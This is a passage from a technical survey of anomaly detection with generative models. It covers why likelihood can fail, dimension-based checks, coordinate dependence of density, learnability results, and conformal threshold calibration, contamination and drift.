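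In the pipe example, the regret is 0.003 for the ordinary reading and about 1 for the overheating pipe. It is zero for the broken thermometer, because no other code decodes to a point closer to (2, −2). Regret measures whether the encoder chose a bad code, so it misses inputs that the decoder cannot rebuild from any code.

Other researchers train several models and use their disagreement as a warning. Choi and colleagues subtract the variance of the models' log-likelihoods from their average. Serrà and colleagues report that this gave AUROCs of 1.000 for house numbers and 0.997 for faces against CIFAR-10, but only 0.766 for digits against Fashion-MNIST. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the method's performance. Glazunov and Zarras draw several decoders from a distribution over the network's weights, which avoids training each model separately, and report two simple scores that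 outperformed earlier scores in their tests.

### High density with almost no probability

Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can give anomalies a high density and still never generate them. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a very dense region can hold almost no probability if it is thin enough.

Suppose a model of three-dimensional data is a mixture of two Gaussians that are far apart. The normal component has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 10⁻⁷ in the third, so it is shaped like a thin disc. The anomalous component has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁷ in the other two, so it is shaped like a needle. The needle holds a millionth of the total probability.

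The density at the centre of a Gaussian is its weight divided by (2π)^(3/2) times the product of its standard deviations, which is about 6.3 × 10⁵ for the disc and 6.3 × 10⁶ for the needle. The density at the anomalous point is therefore ten times higher, even though only one sample in a million comes from the needle. The disc has about a million times the needle's probability, but its volume, roughly estimated as probability divided by density, is ten million times larger. In general, with a spread of *σ* in the wide directions, *ε* in the thin ones and a weight of *δ* on the needle, the needle is denser whenever *ε* is less than *σδ*.

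The disc has two wide directions and the needle has one. The local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the dense region. Simple images, such as digits on a black background, can vary in fewer ways than photographs, so a model can give them a high density but almost no probability. It could not do the same for images more complex than its training data. They take up more volume, so a high density there would mean a high probability, and the model would generate such images.

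This account explains why the model loses little by giving simple anomalies a high density, but not why it does so. Kamkari and colleagues point to the local correlations to explain that. They also found that a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave lower likelihoods to images it generated than to MNIST digits, which they take as evidence that poor fit is not the main cause.

#### The two-threshold method

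For a flow, the program estimates the local intrinsic dimension by counting the singular values of the Jacobian, or stretching factors, that exceed a small cut-off. For a diffusion model, it makes many slightly noisy copies of the image and records the direction in which the model would move each one. These directions point back towards the dense surface, so the dimension is the number of values in the image minus the number of independent directions. Kamkari and colleagues set the cut-off from normal data alone, by matching a simpler estimate that uses each training image's nearest neighbours.

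The check rejects an input if its likelihood is below one threshold or its estimated dimension is below another. Unlike a plain likelihood check, it also rejects inputs with high likelihood and low dimension. The table gives the AUROCs that Kamkari and colleagues report. The first four methods use the same normalising flow. Omniglot is a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Training data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Two thresholds, flow | Two thresholds, diffusion model | Normalised autoencoder |
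|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 | 0.912 | 0.995 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.935 | 0.639 | 0.864 | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 | 0.944 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
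| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.796 | 0.852 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.965 |

The complexity correction works well for digits, characters and house numbers, but hardly at all for faces against CIFAR-10. It also worsens detection where plain likelihood already worked. With house numbers as the normal data, it lowered the AUROC for faces from 0.996 to 0.639, and the likelihood ratio lowered it even further. Earlier comparisons mostly left out these reverse pairs because they seemed easy, so the problem didn't show up.

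Results also vary between laboratories. For faces against CIFAR-10, Serrà et al. reported 0.863 for the complexity correction with Glow, while Kamkari et al. got 0.479 with their own flow. Zhang et al. list 0.736 for the same test, but that is Serrà et al.'s figure for CIFAR-100, so it is probably a copying error.

The two-threshold method did at least as well as plain likelihood on every pair, but the way its AUROC is calculated guarantees this. At each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues use the two thresholds that together catch the most anomalies, and they can set the dimension threshold so low that it never rejects anything, which leaves only the likelihood test. Finding the best thresholds requires known anomalies. A working check has to fix both thresholds beforehand, so it would probably do somewhat worse than in the table. Even so, the gain on the hard pairs is far too large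 for this choice of thresholds alone to explain.

Kamkari and colleagues have not applied the method to variational autoencoders, but they expect that the decoder's Jacobian could be used to estimate the dimension. The normalised autoencoder has the best result at distinguishing faces from CIFAR-10 images, but it is designed more for detecting anomalies than for generating high-quality images.

### Avoiding the pixel likelihood

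Some recent work avoids the likelihood of the raw input instead of correcting it. Järve and colleagues' density over a classifier's features is one example. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, keep the variational autoencoder but use only its reconstruction error. Their task is to find small objects at sea from radar echoes, and they train only on echoes without targets. The training loss is

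‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *β* KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

where *x̂* is the reconstruction and *β* sets the weight of the KL divergence. For real-valued data with fixed Gaussian noise, this is the lower bound with its sign reversed and its scale changed, and *β* equals 2*σ*². Once training is over, they discard the KL divergence and set a threshold on the error that rejects 1% of held-out echoes without targets. One of their reasons is that likelihoods are hard to calibrate when inputs contain many values.

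In simulated noise, the detector came close to the best classical methods and beat the ones that also had to learn the noise from data. On real recordings of the sea, it did worse than a standard adaptive detector until the researchers rescaled each echo using the echoes around it. On one rescaled recording, the two detectors combined caught about 80% of targets at signal strengths 1 to 2 decibels lower than the standard detector needed to catch as many. On the other recording, the combination without rescaling could do slightly worse than the standard detector alone.

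## Whether low density can define an anomaly

The radar researchers set the likelihood aside partly because it is hard to calibrate for large inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give a more basic reason to distrust density. Most of the failures described so far involve a model that fits the data imperfectly, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that density would be an unreliable test even if it were known exactly, because changing the numbers used to describe an input can change its density without changing whether it is an anomaly.

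### The argument from re-description

A photograph of a cracked valve can be stored as a grid of pixel values or as a losslessly compressed file. A program can convert either into the other, so they contain the same information, and the valve is cracked whichever one we use. Le Lan and Dinh likewise treat being anomalous as a property of the object, and the numbers that describe the object only as evidence of it.

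"Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" concludes that an ideal detector should give the same result under any continuous, invertible change in how the data are described. This invariance principle applies only to a detector with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, since some descriptions are easier to learn from when data are limited. The paper compares it with classification, where a rule that accepts points more than 1 from the origin tests a sum of squares in Cartesian coordinates and the radius in polar coordinates, but accepts the same points in both.

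Density violates the principle because rewriting *x* as *y* = *f*(*x*) divides the density at each point by the slope of *f* there. This is the change-of-variables formula that normalising flows use.

Which of two inputs has the lower density can depend on how the inputs are recorded. Suppose that normal inputs *x* lie between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*. The density is 0.2 at *x* = 0.1 and 1.8 at *x* = 0.9. If the same inputs are recorded as *y* = *x*⁴, the density of *y* is 2*x* divided by the slope 4*x*³. The first input now has density 50 and the second about 0.6, so their order is reversed.

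| Coordinate | Density of the input at *x* = 0.1 | Density of the input at *x* = 0.9 | What a check rejects if it removes the sparsest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.2 | 1.8 | inputs with *x* below 0.22 |
| *x*² | 1 | 1 | no particular inputs, since all densities are equal |
| *x*⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | inputs with *x* above 0.97 |

Changing coordinates does not change probabilities, so 2% of inputs fall between *x* = 0.05 and *x* = 0.15 whichever coordinate is used. But the check that uses *x* and the check that uses *x*⁴ reject entirely different inputs, and we cannot tell from the densities which check is right.

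Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can obtain almost any ranking this way. Choose a positive function *s* that never gets too close to zero, and replace *x* with

*z* = ∫₀ˣ *p*(*t*)/*s*(*t*) d*t*

The density of the new coordinate at each input is then exactly *s*(*x*). In the example, choosing *s*(*x*) = 1/(2*x*²) gives *z* = *x*⁴. For an input of many numbers, changing only the last one is enough. Typicality tests fail too, because if the density is the same everywhere, as it is for *x*², every input has exactly the average log density and counts as typical.

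Whether the centre of a Gaussian seems anomalous also depends partly on coordinates. A standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions is densest at its centre, yet almost no samples fall near it. The density of the distance *r* from the centre is proportional to *r*⁹⁹exp(−*r*²/2), which is zero at the centre and peaks at *r* = 9.95. In a review of Le Lan and Dinh's paper, appliedAI TransferLab points out that people who call the centre anomalous are judging similarity only by distance from the centre.

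Nobody stores images in coordinates designed to fool a detector, but the usual coordinates can also mislead. Le Lan and Dinh generated a 125 × 125 image pixel by pixel. Nearly all the pixels were shades of black, about one in a thousand was white, and about one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. The blacks cover a range of colours a thousand times larger than the whites do, so the two have the same density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A perfect density model would therefore reject the grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, and accept the white ones, which stand out. (The paper gives the weight of the white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.)

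### An encoder as a choice of coordinates

Latent densities depend on the coordinates the encoder uses. Adding any invertible function as the last step of an autoencoder's encoder, and its inverse as the first step of the decoder, doesn't change the output for any input, so every reconstruction error stays the same. The latent densities can change, however, so a density check may reject different inputs.

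Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) note in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that any linear change of coordinates keeps the ranking of densities, as the switch from centimetres to metres did. A linear autoencoder's choice of the matrix *C* therefore doesn't affect the ranking, but non-linear encoders have much more freedom.

Suppose the encoder for the pipe returned the share of normal codes below *z* instead of *z* itself. The new codes would spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a density of 1. The overheating pipe, whose log density was 100 below the peak, would then have the same density as an ordinary reading. With exact arithmetic, the decoder could still rebuild (10, 10), but a real computer would round the new code to 1 and could not recover the reading.

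Training a variational autoencoder pulls its codes towards a standard Gaussian, which rules out most choices of *f*, but Le Lan and Dinh show that this isn't enough if the code has two or more numbers. For any two codes, there is a continuous, invertible map that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but exchanges the densities of the two codes. The map first spreads the codes evenly over a square, then draws a circle around the two codes, stretching the square first if necessary so that the circle fits. It rotates the two codes by half a turn about their midpoint, rotates codes further out by less, and leaves those at the edge of the circle still. This rotation doesn't change areas, so the codes are still evenly spread, and undoing the earlier steps restores the Gaussian with the two codes swapped.

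Even so, sparse regions of latent space often decoded badly in the experiments on molecules and images. One likely reason is that a trained decoder's output usually changes gradually with the code, so training at one code also limits what the decoder returns for codes nearby in the coordinates it was trained on. Density in those coordinates can therefore be evidence about the decoder, even if it can't define an anomaly. That evidence applies only to one network, because training again from different starting weights produces different coordinates, and a density check on the retrained network may reject different inputs.

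### Objections to the invariance principle

The machine-learning conference ICLR rejected Le Lan and Dinh's paper. According to appliedAI TransferLab, this was mainly because the reviewers did not accept the invariance principle. The paper later appeared in the journal *Entropy*.

TransferLab agrees with the reviewers that the principle is too strong, and illustrates this with the example of physicists studying a new particle. The particle's state is a number between 0 and 1. All states are equally common, except in one of *n* equal intervals, where they are half as common. The physicists want to find that interval. Their instrument can't measure a state, but it can show which of two particles has the higher one. They therefore compare each particle with many others and record the share with lower states.

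These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 no matter where the unusual interval lies, so even unlimited data on them would not reveal it. If the physicists could measure the states directly, a histogram would show the dip. But a detector that obeys the principle must give matching results for the states and the shares, so it fails on both. TransferLab shows that in at least one of the *n* possible cases, at most a fraction 2/*n* of the region such a detector flags is unusual, which is 2% for 100 intervals.

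The principle rules out far more than density-based detection. If a detector obeys it and learns only from normal data, then for one-dimensional inputs it must flag the same percentiles of every dataset. It might reject the lowest 2% and the highest 3%, for example, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Le Lan and Dinh's principle is better suited to defining an anomaly than to learning to detect one. If being an anomaly is a fact about the object, the definition shouldn't depend on the file format used to store it. But a program that learns from normal data needs some idea of which inputs are similar, and a choice of coordinates supplies one. TransferLab roughly agrees, recommending an invariant definition of the problem but not invariant learning methods. Le Lan and Dinh also want designers to state their prior knowledge instead of hiding it in the coordinates, so they and TransferLab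 disagree less than TransferLab's rejection of invariant learning methods suggests.

Another reply is to deny that being anomalous is a fact about the object. Shell Nº5's *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* (2020) considers defining anomalies as the inputs with low density in their original form. A perfect density model would then find every anomaly by definition. But the original form often depends on arbitrary engineering choices. For example, Le Lan and Dinh note that manufacturers tuned photographic film and image sensors to a standard reference picture, the "Shirley card". This reply also fails if an anomaly is defined as an input from a different source, because re-describing an input doesn't change its source.

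Shell Nº5 prefers a weaker version of the principle, in which density must stay the same only under changes known not to matter. Rotating a molecule doesn't change what it is, so a model should give both orientations the same density. Swapping the two thermometers' readings should also make no difference, and the model of the pipe already has this property. The weaker principle restricts the coordinates but doesn't determine them, since *x* and *x*⁴ can both respect the same symmetry.

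#### Where the density is zero

Zero density could define an anomaly because, unlike low density, it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If normal inputs never occur in some region, no smooth, reversible change of coordinates can make them occur there.

Le Lan and Dinh exclude this case by assuming that the density is positive everywhere. They concede that CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers might have no images in common, but note that adding the slightest Gaussian noise to either set would give every image a positive density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, assume instead that normal inputs and anomalies never overlap. They therefore blame poorly fitted models for the high likelihoods that anomalies receive. The two papers differ mainly in this assumption. We can't tell from a finite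 dataset which assumption is right, because a region with no training examples may have a density of zero or a very low one.

### When anomalies are spread evenly

Bishop showed in 1994 that if anomalies are spread evenly over a region, the best decision rule in that region is a threshold on the density of the normal data. Järve and colleagues extend this result to the AUROC.

Let *p*(*x*) be the density of normal inputs and *q*(*x*) the density of anomalies. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that ranking inputs by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) catches the most anomalies at every false-alarm rate, so it also gives the highest possible AUROC. If *q* is constant, this ranking is the same as ranking from lowest to highest *p*(*x*), so density alone is optimal.

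The proof depends on the coordinates in which the anomalies are evenly spread. Suppose they are uniform in *x* in the earlier example. A check based on the density of *x* has an AUROC of 0.67, which is the best any score can achieve because normal inputs and anomalies overlap. A check based on the density of *x*² has an AUROC of 0.5, and one based on *x*⁴ has 0.33. If the anomalies are instead uniform in *x*⁴, the check based on *x*⁴ has 0.67 and the check based on *x* has 0.33.

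Using the theorem to decide whether density is a good score therefore requires knowing in which coordinates the anomalies are uniform. Järve and colleagues state this limit and suggest that such coordinates may always exist, but leave the proof for later. If the distribution of anomalies were known, Le Lan and Dinh's method for spreading points evenly would usually produce such coordinates, but one could then compute *q*/*p* directly, without the theorem.

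The assumption that anomalies are uniformly distributed also requires a boundary, because a uniform distribution over an infinite space would have a total probability of infinity or zero, not one. If the latent space is unbounded, the designer has to decide how far out anomalies can lie, but this choice doesn't change the ranking of points inside the boundary.

### Ratios of densities

The ratio *p*/*q*, where *q* is the density of anomalies, doesn't change with the coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same slope. For anomalies uniform in *x*, the ratio is 1.8 at *x* = 0.9 and 0.2 at *x* = 0.1. In the coordinate *x*⁴, the ratios at these two inputs are still 0.62/0.34 = 1.8 and 50/250 = 0.2.

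The probability that an input is an anomaly is invariant too. If a share *ε* of all inputs are anomalies, this probability is

*εq*(*x*) / (*εq*(*x*) + (1 − *ε*)*p*(*x*))

If *ε* is 1%, the input at *x* = 0.1 has a 4.8% chance of being an anomaly, and the input at *x* = 0.9 has a 0.6% chance, whichever coordinate one uses. TransferLab recommends this formula as the invariant definition of the problem.

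But the ratio requires a model of the anomalies, which a user with only normal data doesn't have. Le Lan and Dinh call this model an explicit guess. In the likelihood ratios of the previous section, the guess is the second model, such as a file compressor or a model trained on altered images. Using density alone also involves a guess, since density is the ratio with *q* held constant in whatever coordinates the data have. Partly for this reason, Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio is a principled method and not merely a repair for density.

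A poorly chosen reference distribution can make the ratio useless. Aneja and colleagues trained a classifier to correct a variational autoencoder's prior. It estimates the ratio of the aggregate posterior to the prior, so its output would stay the same if we expressed the codes in different coordinates. But if the pipe's training codes follow the prior exactly, the ratio is 1 at every code, including the overheating pipe's. The prior is a reasonable reference for finding holes, but comparing against it can't identify a code that is improbable under both distributions.

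TransferLab notes that, without examples of anomalies, people usually assume that anomalies are rare, overlap little with normal data and are not concentrated in one place. These assumptions lead back to thresholding the density. They at least make clear when the method should work, but whether anomalies are concentrated again depends on the coordinates.

### Particle masses and their logarithms

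Kasieczka and colleagues measured how much the choice of coordinates affects three real detectors: an autoencoder that uses reconstruction error, a normalising flow that uses density, and a classifier that estimates a density ratio. The classifier learned to distinguish a purely normal sample from one in which 10% of the examples were anomalies, without labels for individual examples.

In the first test, each input had two numbers. Normal values came from a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies from one with mean 1, both with standard deviation 1. All three detectors worked reasonably well. The researchers then replaced each value with its percentile among normal values, which makes the normal data uniform. After this change, the autoencoder and the flow could no longer find the anomalies.

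A third version replaced each value *x* with tanh(*x* + 2), which squeezes high values together. The density of normal data at *x* = 1, where the anomalies are centred, became about four times the density at *x* = 0. The autoencoder and the flow now tended to keep the anomalies and reject normal inputs. The classifier did equally well in all three versions.

The researchers chose those changes to produce extreme results, but their second test used a change that physicists make routinely. The data were simulated proton collisions, each producing two jets, and the anomalies came from a hypothetical heavy particle. The masses of the jets vary widely, so physicists often use their logarithms. If the two masses are *m*₁ and *m*₂, taking logarithms multiplies the density of each collision by *m*₁*m*₂.

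Kasieczka and colleagues fitted a flow to ordinary collisions in each of two sets of coordinates and selected the 1% of collisions with the lowest density. The two selections shared only about 20% of their collisions. The choice of coordinates also changed how well the flow and the autoencoder found the hypothetical particle, with a larger change for the autoencoder, but it did not change how well the classifier found it.

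This is the best evidence that the problem affects ordinary practice, although it comes from a single kind of data. The effect on finding the particle was also milder than in the first test. Kasieczka and colleagues recommend trying several coordinate systems before reporting how well a detector works, but they don't recommend giving up density methods.

The classifier's advantage helps little when checking one reconstruction at a time, because the classifier needs a sample that contains many anomalies of the same kind. In *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) explain that with no anomalies in the mixed sample, the classifier can only learn random differences between two sets of normal data. They recommend it for finding groups of anomalies, and recommend density-based detectors where no such sample exists, for example when events must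 be classified as they arrive. They consider dependence on coordinates a fundamental limitation of density-based detectors.

### What normal data alone cannot teach

The argument from re-description is about density, but other results apply to every method that learns only from normal data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which anomalies matter. For any fixed score, a source of anomalies could produce only the inputs with the most normal scores.

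Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) work out the conditions in more detail in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They consider a class of rules that accept or reject inputs and a set of possible situations, each pairing a source of normal data with a source of anomalies. Training uses only normal examples. Detection is "learnable" if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best rule in the class as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

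If the set contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any class with at least two rules that accept different inputs. This is because normal inputs and anomalies can overlap, and where they do, the best rule depends on how common anomalies are, which cannot be learned from normal examples.

Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable if the class meets three conditions:

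- For every input, at least one rule in the class rejects it.
- The number of inputs that a rule can accept has no upper limit.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

Neural networks with a fixed architecture generally meet these conditions when there are infinitely many possible inputs. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible, so the result shows how much harder the problem is without examples of anomalies. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUROC, so ranking inputs without setting a threshold does not avoid the problem.

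The theorem means that no training method is guaranteed to work for every kind of anomaly, though a detector won't necessarily fail on a particular kind. Fang and colleagues also describe cases where detection is learnable, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite and normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap. Digital images technically qualify, since they have a limited number of pixels and colours, but the class of detection rules must then contain almost every conceivable rule.

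In another case, normal data have a finite number of possible sources and the data space is bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each source, a single rule is nearly the best both on the normal data and on every kind of anomaly that might occur alongside them. A hospital that worried only about scans of the wrong body part might meet this condition, but it would not if the anomalies could also include chest X-rays that look almost normal despite showing an unfamiliar disease.

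Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary by situation. Detection is still not always learnable when the only assumption is that normal inputs and anomalies don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of normal examples could have come from infinitely many sources, and an input that is normal for one source may be anomalous for another.

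Detection becomes possible under the extra assumption that every anomaly is more than a known distance *τ* from every possible normal input. Garov and Chaudhuri use a method that accepts an input only if it would not be an anomaly in any situation consistent with the training data. Under the distance assumption, the method accepts exactly the inputs within *τ* of a training example, so it is a nearest-neighbour check like the one for the stars in 47 Tucanae. If the normal data also fit in a region of known size, the same number of training examples is enough in every situation.

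Detection is also learnable if the two sources don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly enough, or if the normal inputs have a density and fill a convex region (one without dents or holes). In the convex case, however, no fixed number of examples is enough for every situation, even if the region's size is known.

All these assumptions depend on the coordinates. Two sources that don't overlap still won't after a continuous, reversible change of coordinates, but non-overlap alone is not enough for learning. Such a change can alter distance, smoothness and convexity. Normal codes and anomalies could be 0.2 apart in one encoder's latent space and 0.001 apart in another's, and a round cluster of normal codes in the first could be a crescent in the second, with anomalies in the hollow.

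## Choosing a threshold and deciding what to reject

Normal data are enough to control how often a check rejects normal inputs, though they can't show which anomalies it will miss. The usual method is to score some normal inputs held out of training and set the threshold at a quantile of their scores. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the check rejects any new input whose score exceeds the 950th lowest. A network often reconstructs its training inputs better than new ones, so a threshold set on training scores would be too low and would reject more normal inputs than intended.

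### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns the same comparison into a number for each input. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the standard formula:

*p* = (1 + the number of calibration inputs at least as anomalous as the test input) / (*n* + 1)

The calibration inputs here are the *n* held-out normal inputs. If 20 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as a new input, its p-value is 21/1,000, or 0.021. A check that rejects every input with a p-value of *α* or less rejects a normal input with probability at most *α*. This bound holds for any score, though a useless score would catch few anomalies.

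The guarantee holds because a new input that is normal, like the *n* calibration inputs, is equally likely to hold any rank among the *n* + 1 inputs. With 999 calibration inputs, its chance of being among the 50 most anomalous of the 1,000 is therefore 5%. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the inputs is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but readings from a machine that is wearing out are not.

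With 50 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a check with an *α* of 1% would never reject anything.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that someone might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that a user has only one such set, which may give a false-alarm rate above *α*. With an *α* of 5%, the standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate between calibration sets is about 2.2 percentage points for sets of 99 inputs and 0.7 points for sets of 999. Bates and colleagues construct more conservative p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but using them sometimes means catching fewer anomalies.

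Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates how many normal images a factory needs to limit its false-alarm rate with a given confidence. Suppose the factory wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1%. The highest threshold it can set is the highest score among its calibration images. That threshold is still too low if none of those images comes from the most anomalous 1% of normal images. With 150 images, the probability of this is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%, and it takes 299 images to bring it below 5%. With only 150, the lowest limit the factory can be 95% sure of meeting is 1.98%.

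Deng also tested three detectors on inspection images, using 150 normal images and a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The average rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%, so the extra assurance made the check stricter than necessary. One detector had an AUROC of 0.974 on one type of image but caught only 70.7% of the small point defects. Across three splits of the normal images, the share it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, while its AUROC varied by only about 0.006. The 33 defects were the same each time, so the difference came entirely from which normal images Deng used to build and calibrate the detector.

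### How many rejections are right

When anomalies are rare, most rejections can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and a check catches 90% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are anomalies, and the check catches 90 of them. It also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only 90 of its 5,085 rejections, or 1.8%, are right.

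If a share *π* of inputs are anomalies, and the check catches a share *t* of them with a false-alarm rate of *f*, the share of rejections that are right is

*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) stresses that *t* and *f* carry over from one pool of inputs to another, but the share of alerts that are correct does not. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of the images in a stream were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% of an ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times higher.

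For half the rejections in the first example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% with no loss of detection. A p-value that small is possible only with at least about 1,100 calibration inputs.

When inputs arrive in batches, a user can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which makes *α* the limit on the expected share of rejections that are wrong. The program sorts the *m* p-values in a batch, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *kα*/*m*, and rejects the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds on average for conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set.

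In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues, the target was for 20% of rejections to be wrong. The actual share was 18%, and the check caught 99% of the anomalies. Rare anomalies are harder to catch. If a batch of 1,000 inputs contains one anomaly, rejecting only that input at the 20% target requires a p-value of at most 0.0002, and therefore at least 4,999 calibration inputs.

### Anomalies in the calibration data

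People rarely check every input they collect as normal, so the calibration set usually contains some anomalies. Suppose 100 of 2,000 calibration inputs are anomalies, and all of them score higher than every normal input. If the target is to reject 1% of normal inputs, the check rejects inputs that score above the 20th-highest calibration score. It would catch only about a fifth of similar anomalies, even though the score separates the two groups perfectly.

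Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect in six tests with CIFAR-10 photographs as normal data. With 5% anomalies in the calibration data and a target of 1%, the average false-alarm rate was 0.4%. With clean calibration data, the detector would have caught almost twice as many anomalies.

Discarding the highest-scoring 5% of the calibration data removes unusual normal inputs along with anomalies, and it raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%. Having a person label the 50 highest-scoring inputs and removing only the true anomalies worked better. This caught about 1.8 times as many anomalies as calibrating on the contaminated set did, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. When Bashari and colleagues instead labeled 50 randomly chosen inputs and calibrated on only the normal ones, the check caught no anomalies,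 because the set was too small to give a p-value as low as 1%.

If the anomalies score lower than normal inputs, as blank images do when the score is reconstruction error, they pull the threshold down instead and cause extra false alarms. Anomalies in the training data cause a separate problem by making their own part of latent space look dense, as happened with ARES.

### Drift

A threshold can also become wrong when normal inputs change. Suppose the pipe with two thermometers runs warmer in summer, so that its codes centre on 1 instead of 0. A density threshold that rejected 5% of readings in winter would now reject 17%, even though both thermometers work and the pipe is safe.

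Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, measured a more abrupt change with surveillance video. The detector scored each frame by its distance from the nearest normal frames, using features from an existing image network. Its average AUROC was 0.704 when the normal and test frames came from the same dataset and 0.499 when they came from different ones. With different datasets, the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames gave a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour at 36,000 frames an hour. The median was 26,406 even with the same dataset, so the detector was far from usable before any drift.

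The density of single inputs cannot reveal some changes, because each input still looks normal on its own. Mittag and colleagues simulated a spacecraft landing and delayed its sensor readings by up to ten steps, so each reading was an ordinary one from a moment earlier. The best of eight detectors, which predicted each state from the previous state and action, reached an AUROC of only 0.697. The same detector reached 0.869 when the spacecraft's response to its engines changed gradually over 200 steps.

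A team can watch for drift by counting rejections. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses an *α* of 0.001 on data recorded every ten seconds, which should give about one false alarm every three hours. If alarms become much more frequent, either anomalies have become more common or the normal data have changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that conformal monitoring tends to raise an alarm only after performance has fallen, and that it does not identify which patients are affected.

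Recalibrating on recent inputs restores the false-alarm rate, but it can make the check accept a slowly developing fault. For time series, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) weights the calibration scores unequally.

Exchangeability also fails when someone chooses inputs to get past the check, and detectors that do well on natural anomalies can fail on such inputs.

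### Rare but legitimate inputs

A 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all normal inputs, so the check may reject some kinds far more often than others. Suppose 1% of a hospital's normal scans are of children, and their codes lie in a sparse region because the training set contained few children's scans. The check could reject every child's scan and still meet its 5% target if it rejected about 4% of adults' scans.

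Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider had the same problem when they used an autoencoder to look for unusual collisions. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, explains that collisions with a very high mass would have counted as anomalous merely for being rare, so the CMS team made the threshold depend on mass to avoid favouring them.

A hospital could similarly calibrate children's scans separately. It would need at least 19 of them to reject any at a 5% rate, and several hundred for a stable threshold. This would equalise the rejection rates but not the quality of the reconstructions. If the decoder rebuilds children's scans badly because it has seen few of them, a looser threshold would release more bad images. The hospital would then need to add more children's scans to the training set.

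### Tests on medical scans and maps of the sky

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) tested adding a density check to existing medical classifiers. They fitted a normalising flow to the features that a classifier computes and rejected images whose features had low density. The classifier does not need retraining, which matters if a regulator has approved it in a fixed form.

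The first test used small CT images of abdominal organs as normal data. The check's AUROC was 0.938, compared with 0.881 for the best of ten other methods. It detected photographs of skin and blood cells perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.782 on CT images of the same organs seen from the front instead of in cross-section. A threshold that caught 95% of all anomalies also rejected 36% of normal images.

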